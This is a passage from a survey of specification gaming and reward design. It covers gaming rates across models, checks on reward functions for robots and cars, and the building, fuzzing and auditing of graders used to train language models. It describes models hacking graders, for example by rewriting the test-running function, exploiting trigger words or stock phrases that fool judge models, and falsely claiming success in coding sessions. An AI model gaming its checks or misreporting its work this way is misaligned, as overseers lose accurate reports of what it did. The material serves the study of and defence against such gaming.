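rate of gaming = P(honest attempt fails) × P(model tries a loophole) × P(loophole works)

Suppose a weaker model cannot solve 60% of a set of tasks honestly, and a stronger one cannot solve 10%. When stuck, each tries a loophole 30% of the time, and the loophole works 20% of the time for the weaker model and 90% for the stronger one. The weaker model games 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 3.6% of the tasks, and the stronger one 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 2.7%. If the stronger model then gets harder tasks and cannot solve 60% of them honestly, its rate rises to 16.2%, although it is no more willing to cheat.

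ImpossibleBench sets the first of these probabilities to 1, since no honest attempt can succeed, so stronger models tend to look worse on it. They tend to look better on ordinary tasks because they get stuck less often. Consistent with this, Rogero reports that in a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, models that didn't game the standard tasks sometimes gamed harder versions.

How readily a model tries loopholes depends heavily on its training. Reinforcement learning on tasks with loopholes seems to make it more likely to try them, and developers can also train against this. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's view that cheating is shaped by training techniques "and not just raw capability". The low rates on Gray Swan's tracker are the best evidence so far that a very capable model can rarely game its objectives. They don't show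 that gaming would stay rare on tasks at the limit of the model's ability, where people will most want to use it.

To settle the question, researchers would have to hold difficulty constant relative to the model. They could give each model tasks that it solves honestly about half the time, with the same prompt and a known loophole in every task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) provides part of this method by planting loopholes in an established set of programming tasks, so that a program can detect whether an agent has used one without a human or a language model as judge. If researchers also recorded failed attempts to cheat, they could separate how often a model tries from how often it succeeds. Repeating the test on successive models from the same developer would show the trend.

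A model might recognize planted loopholes as a test, so researchers would also need random samples of real work. Rogero describes an early attempt at this by the research group Transluce, which examined transcripts of real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Nearly 2% of the sessions had a flagrant or highly consequential case of such behavior. These behaviors overlap only partly with specification gaming, but unlike a list of anecdotes, the sample includes sessions in which the agent did what its user wanted.

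## How reward functions for robots and vehicles are written and checked

Knowing how often agents game their objectives doesn't tell a programmer how to write a better one. Robots and vehicles are a good place to look for methods, because their rewards are usually short formulas that a person can check by hand. A reward for a self-driving car might look like this:

reward = a × progress along the route − b × collisions − c × distance from the centre of the lane

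The designer has to decide what to measure and how large to make the weights a, b and c.

### Trial and error

Most designers guess some weights, train an agent, watch what it does and change the weights. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two US universities, all of whom had designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two had used trial and error on their latest reward. Eighteen judged a reward by watching the agent after training, and 15 by plotting some measure of performance. Only two scored examples of behaviour, although this needs no training and would take only a few minutes to reveal a fault like the tile worth 2.

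*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) also cites the survey as finding that 89% of respondents considered their rewards suboptimal. The answers in the survey's appendix support a slightly lower figure. Four of the 24 respondents said they had seen no suboptimal behaviour after training, so at most 20 (83%) had seen some. Eleven responded by changing the learning algorithm or its settings, so not all of them blamed only the reward. Seven had caught the agent using a loophole.

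### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A designer who tests every reward function with the same learning algorithm may end up with a reward function that works only with that algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, and they measured it in a gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

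The researchers trained agents on 5,196 of these rewards, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores during training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how much the algorithm adjusts after each experience) and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The four comparisons gave values from 0.04 to 0.12, so a reward's rank at one setting was almost no help in predicting its rank at another.

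Most of the 5,196 rewards were arbitrary combinations of numbers, so some of the disagreement could be noise among rewards that hardly ever work. A second, more convincing experiment compared four learning algorithms on 107 expert-written rewards that had the right best policy in at least the easy layouts. Five of the six comparisons gave values between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth gave 0.25. One reward produced about 46 good steps per attempt with one algorithm and almost none with another.

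Booth and colleagues recommend defining two versions of the reward. One states the task, and researchers use it to measure results. The other is for learning, and designers can tune it to suit the algorithm. With a single reward, a researcher who tunes it with one algorithm and then uses it to compare that algorithm with another unintentionally favours the algorithm it was tuned for.

### What experts get wrong

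Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people an hour each to train an agent for Hungry Thirsty. Seventeen were PhD students, and all had used or studied reinforcement learning. They tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions each. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, but 97% of the participants added intermediate rewards.

The correct policy was optimal under 83% of the final reward functions when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners. In the second case, more than half of the participants failed to express a simple task with four numbers, even though they could train an agent and watch the result.

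The researchers also report that 68% of participants (15 of the 22 they could assess) overfitted their rewards. This is a weaker result. A participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had rejected beat their final choice with any of three standard algorithms. The required margin was fairly small, at 20,000 steps over 5,000 attempts, or an average of four steps out of 200 per attempt.

Most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards, which explains the mistakes. One of them gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranking is reasonable, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time.

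When the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller grid, an agent that stays by the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty averages a reward of about 0.18 per step. If it goes to the food and does not get thirsty on the way, it earns 0.3 for each of nine steps, 1 for each of about ten steps of eating, and −1 for each of nine steps back. That makes 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and the average is lower if it gets thirsty sooner, so the best policy is to stay by the water and never eat.

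Only 30% of the participants mentioned rewards adding up over time. Those who did could often find the error by reasoning. One participant noticed that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water.

### Eight sanity checks

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues turned common mistakes into eight checks. They applied the checks to 19 research papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of these papers closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details.

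| Check | What the designer asks | What the driving papers contained |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward guide behaviour as well as measure results, with no guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 rewards clearly guided behaviour, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | Does the reward rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 gave a crash a higher return than staying parked |
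| Indifference points | How much risk does the reward accept? | All 9 accepted more risk than a drunk teenager poses |
| Learnable loopholes | Does the reward encourage bad behaviour seen in the trained agent? | No disasters, but one racing car always kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out a result that matters? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
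| Redundant attributes | Does the reward count one result twice? | No count; penalties for collisions and for repair costs would overlap |
| Trial and error | Did the designers tune the reward to improve the agent's performance? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or what ends an attempt? | 9 of 10 omitted something |

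Failing any of the first four means that the reward has a fault. Failing one of the others is a warning.

These papers included shaping rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight and not changing lanes. These are usually good driving, but penalising lane changes gives the car an incentive not to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

The second check takes only arithmetic. Suppose a designer gives 1 for each kilometre of progress and −3 for a collision. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway has a return of 5 − 3 = 2, which is higher than the 0 for a parked car. For the loophole check, the designer changes the bad behaviour just enough to remove the bad part, then compares the two returns. The tile worth 2 fails this check.

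Finding a missing attribute is easier than measuring it. If a designer measures progress towards the destination as the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway has the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second taxi because it never leaves them stranded.

These papers describe research systems, so the counts may not apply to companies with cars on public roads. The checks find faults, but Knox and colleagues did not use them to write a better reward. They leave that to future work, including a demonstration that an agent can learn to drive from a reward that passes the first three checks.

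### How much risk a reward accepts

The indifference-point check is less obvious than the others. It takes three outcomes, one good, one neutral and one bad, and calculates the risk of the bad outcome at which taking a chance is exactly as good as doing nothing. Suppose a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −100. If the car crashes on a share q of its trips, driving is worth:

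10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 10 − 110q

This is zero when q = 1/11. An agent that maximises this reward will drive unless it crashes on more than one trip in 11. No passenger would accept that risk, even though a penalty of −100 may look severe beside a reward of 10.

Knox and colleagues convert the result into distance. At the indifference point, the car completes ten trips for each crash. If a trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 105 kilometres. A designer who requires at least 500,000 kilometres per crash on the same trips would have to set the reward for a crash to about −500,000.

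By their rough estimate, all nine rewards they could test this way would allow a car to crash at least 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.

Designers have a practical reason to use small crash penalties. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it would correctly learn that staying parked is best and might never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. In both cases, the designer writes down the true value and doesn't treat the training value as a measure of how bad a crash is.

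They also suggest choosing the true value by expressing everything in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. A one in 100 million risk of killing someone on a trip would then cost about 12 cents, which the designer could add directly to the costs of fuel and delay. Other people could see the valuation, though they might reject it.

### Shaping with a guarantee

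Designers who want intermediate rewards can use Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 method, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Its bonus for moving from state s to state s′ depends on the number Φ that the designer gives each state, called the state's potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the grid with the tile, the designer could give the tile a potential of 2 and every other cell 0. With γ = 0.9, stepping onto the tile earns 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8. Stepping off earns 0 − 2 = −2, which is discounted to −1.8 because it comes one step later. Hopping on and off now earns a total of 0, while the goal five steps away is still worth 5.9.

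The same cancellation happens on any path. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses are:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each middle potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last terms remain. If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an attempt can end, the last term is 0. If the attempt never ends, the power of γ shrinks the last term towards 0, provided the potentials are bounded. This leaves −Φ₀, which depends on where the agent started but not on what it did. The bonus therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and keeps the policies in the same order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that, for attempts that never end, this holds for all policies if and only if they share the same starting conditions.

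If a time limit stops the agent on the tile after three steps and the designer hasn't set the final potential to 0, the agent keeps 0.9³ × 2 ≈ 1.46 in reward. This gives it an incentive to be on the tile when time runs out.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure faster learning, because a designer who gives a dead end a high potential will send the agent there first. It doesn't improve the original reward either. If a crash has a higher return than staying parked, it still will after shaping. This is nonetheless the strongest guarantee available for hand-written rewards, and few designers in the driving study seem to have used it. Of the eight closely studied papers with clear shaping, none separated the added rewards from the true one or discussed any such guarantee.

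### Measuring agreement with a person

The preference check finds individual mistakes. Muslimani and colleagues turned it into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of behaviours and says which is better, and the reward gives an order for the same pairs through their returns. The score is a version of Kendall's tau:

score = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

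P is the number of pairs ranked in the same order by the person and the reward, and Q is the number ranked in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. Without ties, the score is (P − Q) ÷ (P + Q).

In the paper's driving example, a safe trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. If a person prefers staying parked to this risky option but agrees with the reward on every other pair, five of the six pairs match and one doesn't, and the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67. If the designer changes the value of a crash to −100, the risky option is worth −1, all six pairs match and the score is 1.

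Calculating this doesn't require knowing the true reward or training an agent. Potential-based shaping also leaves the score unchanged if the behaviours start from the same conditions.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, who chose between rewards for Hungry Thirsty with the aim of satisfying an expert's preferences. When they could see the score as well as the rewards, they chose rewards that produced good policies 41% more often and reported less mental effort. Nine of the 11 preferred having the score. This is direct evidence that a checking method leads people to better rewards, and there is no such evidence for the eight sanity checks. But the study was small and used one simple grid, and the participants chose between existing rewards rather than writing their own.

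A high score also depends on which behaviours the person compares. Someone checking the grid with the tile might rank a direct walk above a detour, and a detour above wandering. The reward could match that ranking on all three pairs and score 1 because hopping was not among the behaviours compared. The score also gives every pair the same weight, so a mistake about crashes lowers it as much as a mistake about which of two safe routes is nicer.

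Software can help find the cases that a designer forgets. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a tool that looks for environments in which the current reward may encourage the wrong behaviour, so that the designer can revise it. Fourteen robotics experts wrote driving rewards, and the researchers judged the resulting behaviour with unit tests that counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions and leaving the road. They kept these tests out of the reward, so no agent trained directly to pass them.

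### Eureka

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues released in 2023, was an early system of this kind. It works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each.
3. A success measure called the fitness function scores the policies, and Eureka keeps the reward with the best one.
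4. GPT-4 receives that reward, along with figures showing how each part of it changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

Eureka runs five rounds per search and repeats the search five times, so it can try up to 400 rewards for one task. GPT-4 can use the figures for each part of a reward to revise it. For instance, if the penalty for spinning too fast stays near zero throughout training, the penalty has no effect and GPT-4 can rewrite it.

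Eureka improved on the benchmark designers' rewards by an average of 52% across the 29 simulated tasks. It matched or beat those rewards on all nine general tasks and on 15 of the 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen rapidly, with training that started from easier versions of the task.

The comparison reflects how many rewards Eureka tried as well as its skill at writing them, because it selected from hundreds using the same measure that determined its final result. The human designers had one advantage, because the algorithm settings had been tuned to suit their rewards. Overall, the comparison is good evidence that Eureka finds rewards that are easier to learn from than the human ones.

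The benchmark's designers had supplied the fitness function, which for the robot hands was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so the results are not evidence that Eureka can work out what people want. In Booth and colleagues' terms, people wrote the reward that states the task, and Eureka wrote the one used for learning. Eureka therefore gives little support to the claim that language will replace numerical rewards, because it needs a numerical measure before it can start.

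### Reward Design Agent

A fitness function can also record a success without checking how the robot achieved it. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking up to a package, standing behind it, and pushing it to a target while keeping in contact with it. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package to the target instead, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

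The Reward Design Agent system adds a step in which a model evaluates recordings of the robot. GPT-5, which processes images as well as text, first splits the instruction into subtasks, such as placing both hands on the box. It writes several reward functions, each with a part for every subtask, and a learning algorithm trains a policy on each function. GPT-5 then uses recordings of the policies to score each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. The system keeps the reward function with the best average score, and GPT-5 revises both the list of subtasks and the code.

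In one round, the humanoid pushed the box with its chest. GPT-5 scored the hand-contact task 0.5 and noted that the robot was leaning on the box. It then changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the box by a measure of contact from whichever hand was touching it less. If either hand was off the box, that measure was 0 and the robot received no reward for moving it.

Lee and colleagues compared the system with Eureka and with the benchmarks' own rewards on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. The success rate comes from the benchmark, and the alignment rate comes from another model that assesses, from videos, how well the robot followed the instruction.

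| Reward | Tabletop: success | Tabletop: alignment | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Human, with intermediate rewards | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Human, success only | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

(The paper's text gives slightly higher humanoid figures for the human rewards, 0.08 and 0.25.)

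On the humanoid tasks, Eureka succeeded more often but followed the instruction less well. A further experiment with one task of each kind suggests that visual analysis of the behaviour explains most of the difference in how well the instruction was followed. Eureka's alignment rose from 0.31 to 0.82 when the researchers gave it the visual analysis and let it start each round from the previous best policy. Starting from the previous policy accounted for only 0.04 of the increase.

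However, the alignment figures depend on two models from the same company. GPT-5 chose the rewards by watching videos, and the older GPT-4.1 produced the final ratings the same way. A fault that both models miss would raise the score without improving the behaviour. Eureka also had no chance to adapt to this kind of rating. The package example is convincing because anyone can see the difference between pushing and throwing, but Lee and colleagues report no human ratings.

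### Who decides what counts as success

Systems like these differ most in who or what chooses between the rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes 14 of them, including these five:

| System | How it compares or judges rewards |
|---|---|
| Eureka | The benchmark's success measure |
| Reward Design Agent | A model's scores for recorded behaviour |
| REvolve | People's preferences between videos |
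| Text2Reward, interactive version | A person's written comments on videos |
| A system for the racing game Gran Turismo | A model's preferences between driving clips, then a person's comments on the winner |

The same paper ran six of the systems with the same language models and nearly equal amounts of training (one system used far less). A version of REvolve that used the benchmark's measure in place of human judgments did best overall, and the other systems performed surprisingly similarly. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped. Successive rounds generally didn't bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own reward. As with the experts' rewards for Hungry Thirsty, a reward that is good for training needn't look much like a statement of the task.

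Two of the researchers then watched videos of the robots and rated how fully they had completed each task and how natural the behaviour looked. The completion ratings agreed fairly well with the benchmark's scores for robot-arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78), but much less well for tasks in which a robot cares for a patient (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26). One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Video doesn't show force, so a model that watches videos could easily miss this too.

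These correlations are rough because there were only two raters, both on the research team. The raters also agreed less about naturalness than about completion, and an odd-looking walk may still be useful. The researchers also ran a much less subjective test of the humanoid benchmark, writing simple programs that made the robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place. These programs scored at least 75% of the available reward on tasks meant to measure walking and crawling.

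The benchmark's designers wrote that reward by hand, and an automated search that relies on it will inherit the fault. Eureka and Reward Design Agent are the best-supported methods for producing better training rewards, at least by their developers' chosen measures. The sanity checks have so far been shown only to find faults, but a designer can apply them to the success measure before giving it to such a system. Scoring a robot that rocks in place is a version of the preference check, and it takes far less computing than training 40 policies on rewards that a language model wrote.

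## How graders for language models are built and tested

A designer can check a robot's reward by scoring a few made-up runs, but a language model may train on thousands of tasks, each with its own grader. No one designer can check that many by hand, and laboratories buy many of the graders from other companies.

### The trade in training environments

In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed people at companies that sell training environments and at the laboratories that use them. The companies often deliver an environment as a container, a package that holds a program along with the files and software it needs. The container might hold a copy of the rental site Airbnb, with a task such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a certain city on certain dates. The grader checks the final answer. One copied website can support hundreds of tasks, while a software project with a known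 bug usually supports just one.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a very complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use. The company Mechanize estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a laboratory that saves $1,000 by buying a bad task may waste more than twice that on computing.

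Specialised start-ups build many of the environments. Older data-labelling companies such as Mercor and Surge also sell them, and their main advantage is that they can staff a large project quickly. Laboratories build some environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret. One founder said that people who write tasks need subject knowledge and prompting skill more than knowledge of machine learning. Several people found quality control harder than recruitment. Managers have to check, among other things, that contractors aren't getting a language model to write the tasks.

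Buyers also care about difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% pass rate has a 73% chance of passing at least once in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98⁶⁴). A task the model never passes may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. Once the model passes about 70% of the time, a laboratory may drop the task for harder ones.

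Loopholes in a grader do more harm when pass rates are low. If a model solves a task legitimately in 2% of its attempts and exploits a loophole in another 2%, half of the attempts that training reinforces are exploits. If the model solved the task legitimately half the time, the same loophole would account for only about 4% of the reinforced attempts.

This helps explain why the interviewees put resistance to gaming first, with one calling it "the minimum". One founder said it takes "many many iterations to check against reward hacking". The founders sell these products, so they have a reason to emphasise the difficulty of making them, but researchers at the laboratories that buy them shared the concern.

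### Testing a grader with wrong answers

Some of these iterations can happen before any model trains on the task. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) uses fuzzing, a software-testing method in which a program generates many odd inputs to find out how another program fails. Ray's fuzzer generates wrong answers and records which ones a grader accepts.

Ray wrote a deliberately faulty grader and a stricter one for each of three kinds of task. In the first, a model answers an arithmetic question. The faulty grader checks only the first number in the response, so it accepts "it could be 12, but the final answer is 15" when the right answer is 12. In the second, a model writes a tool call, a structured request for another program to do something, such as schedule a meeting. The faulty grader checks only that the required fields are present, so it accepts a meeting on the wrong day.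 In the third, a model writes a short program, and the faulty grader accepts one that prints the expected text without calculating anything.

The faulty graders accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict graders accepted none. These percentages aren't estimates for real graders, because Ray planted the faults and aimed the wrong answers at them. A more useful experiment added checks to a faulty grader one at a time, which shows a developer which checks are worth writing. For tool calls, the results were:

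| Check added | Wrong tool calls still accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields only | 87% |
| The right tool | 75% |
| The right values in the fields | 37% |
| No extra fields | 25% |
| No duplicate fields | 12% |
| No text around the request | 0% |

For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the share from 83% to 23%. A check for contradictory answers made no further difference.

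Ray also tested three open-source checkers. Math-Verify, which many developers use for mathematics, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appeared in a sentence but not as a marked final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the task asked for. A checker based on the mathematics library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. The third tool, which checks structured data, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls because it couldn't read any of them, and it would presumably have rejected correct calls in the same format. Ray therefore recommends reporting both a grader's false positives and how many answers it can read.

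A search using only the scores found a false positive within two tries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials. When a simple program repeatedly kept and varied the highest-scoring answers, the average arithmetic score reached 97%, though only 15% of the answers were correct. The program used fixed templates, but a language model can write answers that no fuzzer has generated.

### Testing a grader with altered correct answers

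A developer can also start from a correct answer and change it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark built at Meta, in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone. For each task, a person recorded the shortest list of changes a successful agent must make, such as replying to a certain email. The grader compares this list with what the agent did, using exact rules for details such as which email the agent answered and a language model for details such as the wording of the reply.

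Froger and colleagues altered these lists in ways that should or shouldn't affect the verdict, then checked whether the grader's verdict was correct. For example, a reworded reply should still pass, but a reply to the wrong email should fail. These tests need no new labels, so the researchers could repeat them quickly after every change to the grader. However, they point out that such tests catch only behaviour that someone anticipated.

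They therefore also labelled 450 real runs by hand and compared their grader with a language model that received the same criteria but had no exact rules to help it:

| | Gaia2's grader | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that matched the human label | 98% | 72% |
| Accepted runs that had really succeeded | 99% | 53% |
| Successful runs that it accepted | 95% | 83% |

Almost half the runs that the language model accepted were failures. This is good evidence for using ordinary code wherever an exact check is possible.

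An agent learned to game an early version of Gaia2's grader when Froger and colleagues used it as a reward. On tasks that asked for information, the agent filled its replies with increasingly complicated fragments of code. The replies gave the user no information, but the language model inside the grader accepted them. The researchers stopped this by adding a general check of the reply's style. Their other tests would probably have missed the problem, because an agent has little reason to write such replies until it has trained against the grader.

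### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A grader's error rate before training can be a poor guide to what happens during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of grader errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

Random errors do surprisingly little damage. Suppose a grader accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of correct ones, and its mistakes have nothing to do with what the answer contains. A wrong answer then earns *a* on average and a correct one earns 1 − *b*, so the advantage of being correct is:

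J = 1 − a − b

As long as J is above 0, training still favours correct answers, though more slowly. In one experiment from the review, Lv flipped the grades for 40% of the questions, which reduced J to 0.2. The model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the grades were right. When Lv flipped 50%, J was 0 and the model learned nothing. The formula doesn't fully predict the results, because a different model collapsed when Lv flipped only 30% of the grades.

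Errors that a model can trigger are far more harmful. Egashira and colleagues gave a grader a fault that made it accept wrong answers containing the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and only 0.6% of its answers were correct after training, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader. A similar fault that worked only half the time had no such effect. A model may rarely write the trigger before training, so a developer who tests the grader on a sample of the model's answers from that stage could easily measure an error rate close to zero.

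Different graders tend to make different mistakes:

| Grader | Usual mistake | An example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare an answer with a key | Rejecting correct answers | Four versions of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers equivalent to the key |
| Tests of a program | Accepting wrong programs | An attacker found a wrong fix that passed on 28.5% of sampled tasks from a well-known coding benchmark |
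| A language model | Accepting wrong answers | A lone symbol or a stock opening phrase fooled Llama-3-70B 81% of the time and GPT-4o 15% of the time |

In one exception, researchers had a language model write extra tests to close the loopholes in the coding benchmark, and 62% of those tests rejected the correct fix.

Gupta and Joshi also describe a model trained against a language-model grader that accepted stock phrases. About 94% of the trained model's answers ended up containing only the words "Thought Process:". Adding more graders may not help much, because one study found that nine leading models made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes.

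A more accurate grader is the most common remedy, but it doesn't always produce a much better model. One checker that was far more accurate than Math-Verify improved the trained model's results by only 0.8 percentage points. Repairing individual tasks can be cheap, as when an automated process fixed 9 of 11 programming tasks that models could game for $3.60. But researchers have usually tested each remedy against only one kind of error, and only seven of the studies tested a defence against triggerable errors while a model was training.

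### Why a rising score can hide falling correctness

During training, a developer sees the share of attempts that the grader accepts, which includes false positives (wrong answers it accepts). Suppose 100 attempts produce 30 correct answers, 30 false positives and 40 rejections. The score is 60%. If 100 attempts after further training produce 10 correct answers, 85 false positives and 5 rejections, the score rises to 95%, although the model solves only a third as many tasks as before.

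Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens. Let p be the share of attempts that the grader accepts, and q the share of those accepted attempts that are wrong. Then:

correctness = p × (1 − q)

Correctness falls if q rises quickly enough to outweigh the growth in p. Growth in q can lead to further growth, because training reinforces whatever the grader accepts, so common false positives get more reinforcement than rare ones. Whatever makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also make false positives even more likely.

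In simulations, the outcome depended on how common false positives were at the start. When they made up 10% of accepted answers, correctness and the score both rose. At 50%, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, it rose at first and then fell, so an early check would have wrongly reassured a developer.

Moya and colleagues then tried this with Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint in which only the last two digits were right, so copying the hint was enough to pass. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of examples, 30% of them correct and 30% copied from the hint. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, although only 2.2% of all answers were correct.

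They also proved that a developer can't detect this from the grader's scores and the rest of the training record alone. Two tasks can have the same prompts and the same grader, but the grader accepts only correct answers for one task and some wrong answers for the other. Training produces the same scores and changes the model in the same way for both tasks, so their records are identical no matter how much of this data the developer collects. The proof assumes that nobody has any other information about which answers are correct, but a person or a capable model that reads the answers often does.

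### Spending a limited budget of better checks

Developers often have a more reliable check that is too expensive to run on every attempt, such as a full set of tests or an expert review. Moya and colleagues used such checks, which they call audits, during training to make the false positives they found less likely without changing how fast the share of accepted answers grows. Since accepted answers are either correct or false positives, any reduction in false positives is matched by an equal increase in correct answers. This assumes that the ordinary grader never rejects a correct answer. The model's final answers were correct 97.2% of the time when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% of the time when they audited a random quarter.

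In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked which of a model's attempts a developer should audit first. Their method depends on a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and training reinforces an attempt according to how far its reward is above the group's average.

In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a model made 16 attempts at each programming problem and earned a reward of 3.5 for passing and 0.5 for failing. If only one attempt passes, its reward is 2.81 above the group's average of 0.69. If 12 pass, each is only 0.75 above the average of 2.75. A false positive therefore gets the most reinforcement when few other attempts pass. It is also easier to find in such a group, because there are fewer passing attempts to audit. Li and colleagues audit the groups with the fewest passes first and continue until the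 budget runs out.

Li and colleagues also found that treating a false positive as an ordinary failure isn't enough. If a group has four false positives and twelve failures, lowering the four to the failure reward of 0.5 gives every attempt the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. They set the reward for false positives to −2.5, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it. The four attempts then go from 2.25 above the group's average to 2.25 below it, so training discourages them as strongly as it would have encouraged them.

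The model in this experiment was Qwen3-4B, with four billion parameters. It could game the grader by writing its own version of the function that runs the tests. The researchers started with a copy that already did so successfully in about a quarter of its attempts and trained it for 40 more steps. They audited up to a third of the passing attempts, using the same penalty each time:

| How they chose what to audit | Gamed attempts in the last ten steps |
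|---|---|
| No audits | 53% |
| Single attempts at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Close to 0% |

The last method needed only about half as many audits as the random ones, because fewer attempts passed and had to be audited once the gaming stopped. On new problems, the model gamed the grader in 0.1–0.3% of its attempts, compared with 49–62% after random group audits, but it didn't solve detectably more of the problems. In a second experiment, which used arithmetic puzzles and the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, the model's solve rate was about five percentage points higher than after random group audits.

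Auditing 20% of passing attempts on the programming problems still stopped the gaming, but when only 10% were audited, the gaming rate ended at 40% in one run and 45% in another. A much larger penalty with 10% audited reduced the rate to about 2%, but it later climbed back to 45%, so a developer who stopped measuring at 2% would have thought the problem was solved.

Random audits can work if each correction is scaled up to account for the false positives the audits missed. This also suppressed gaming on the arithmetic puzzles, but the model solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than it did when audits started with the groups that had the fewest passes.

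A worse fault can require using a reliable grader much more often. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect grader on every tenth step delayed the damage from milder faults, but preventing a complete collapse required using it on every second step. Li and colleagues also had a reliable audit that took few resources to run. They warn that if the better check has a blind spot, training will push the model towards it.

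### When the task itself is broken

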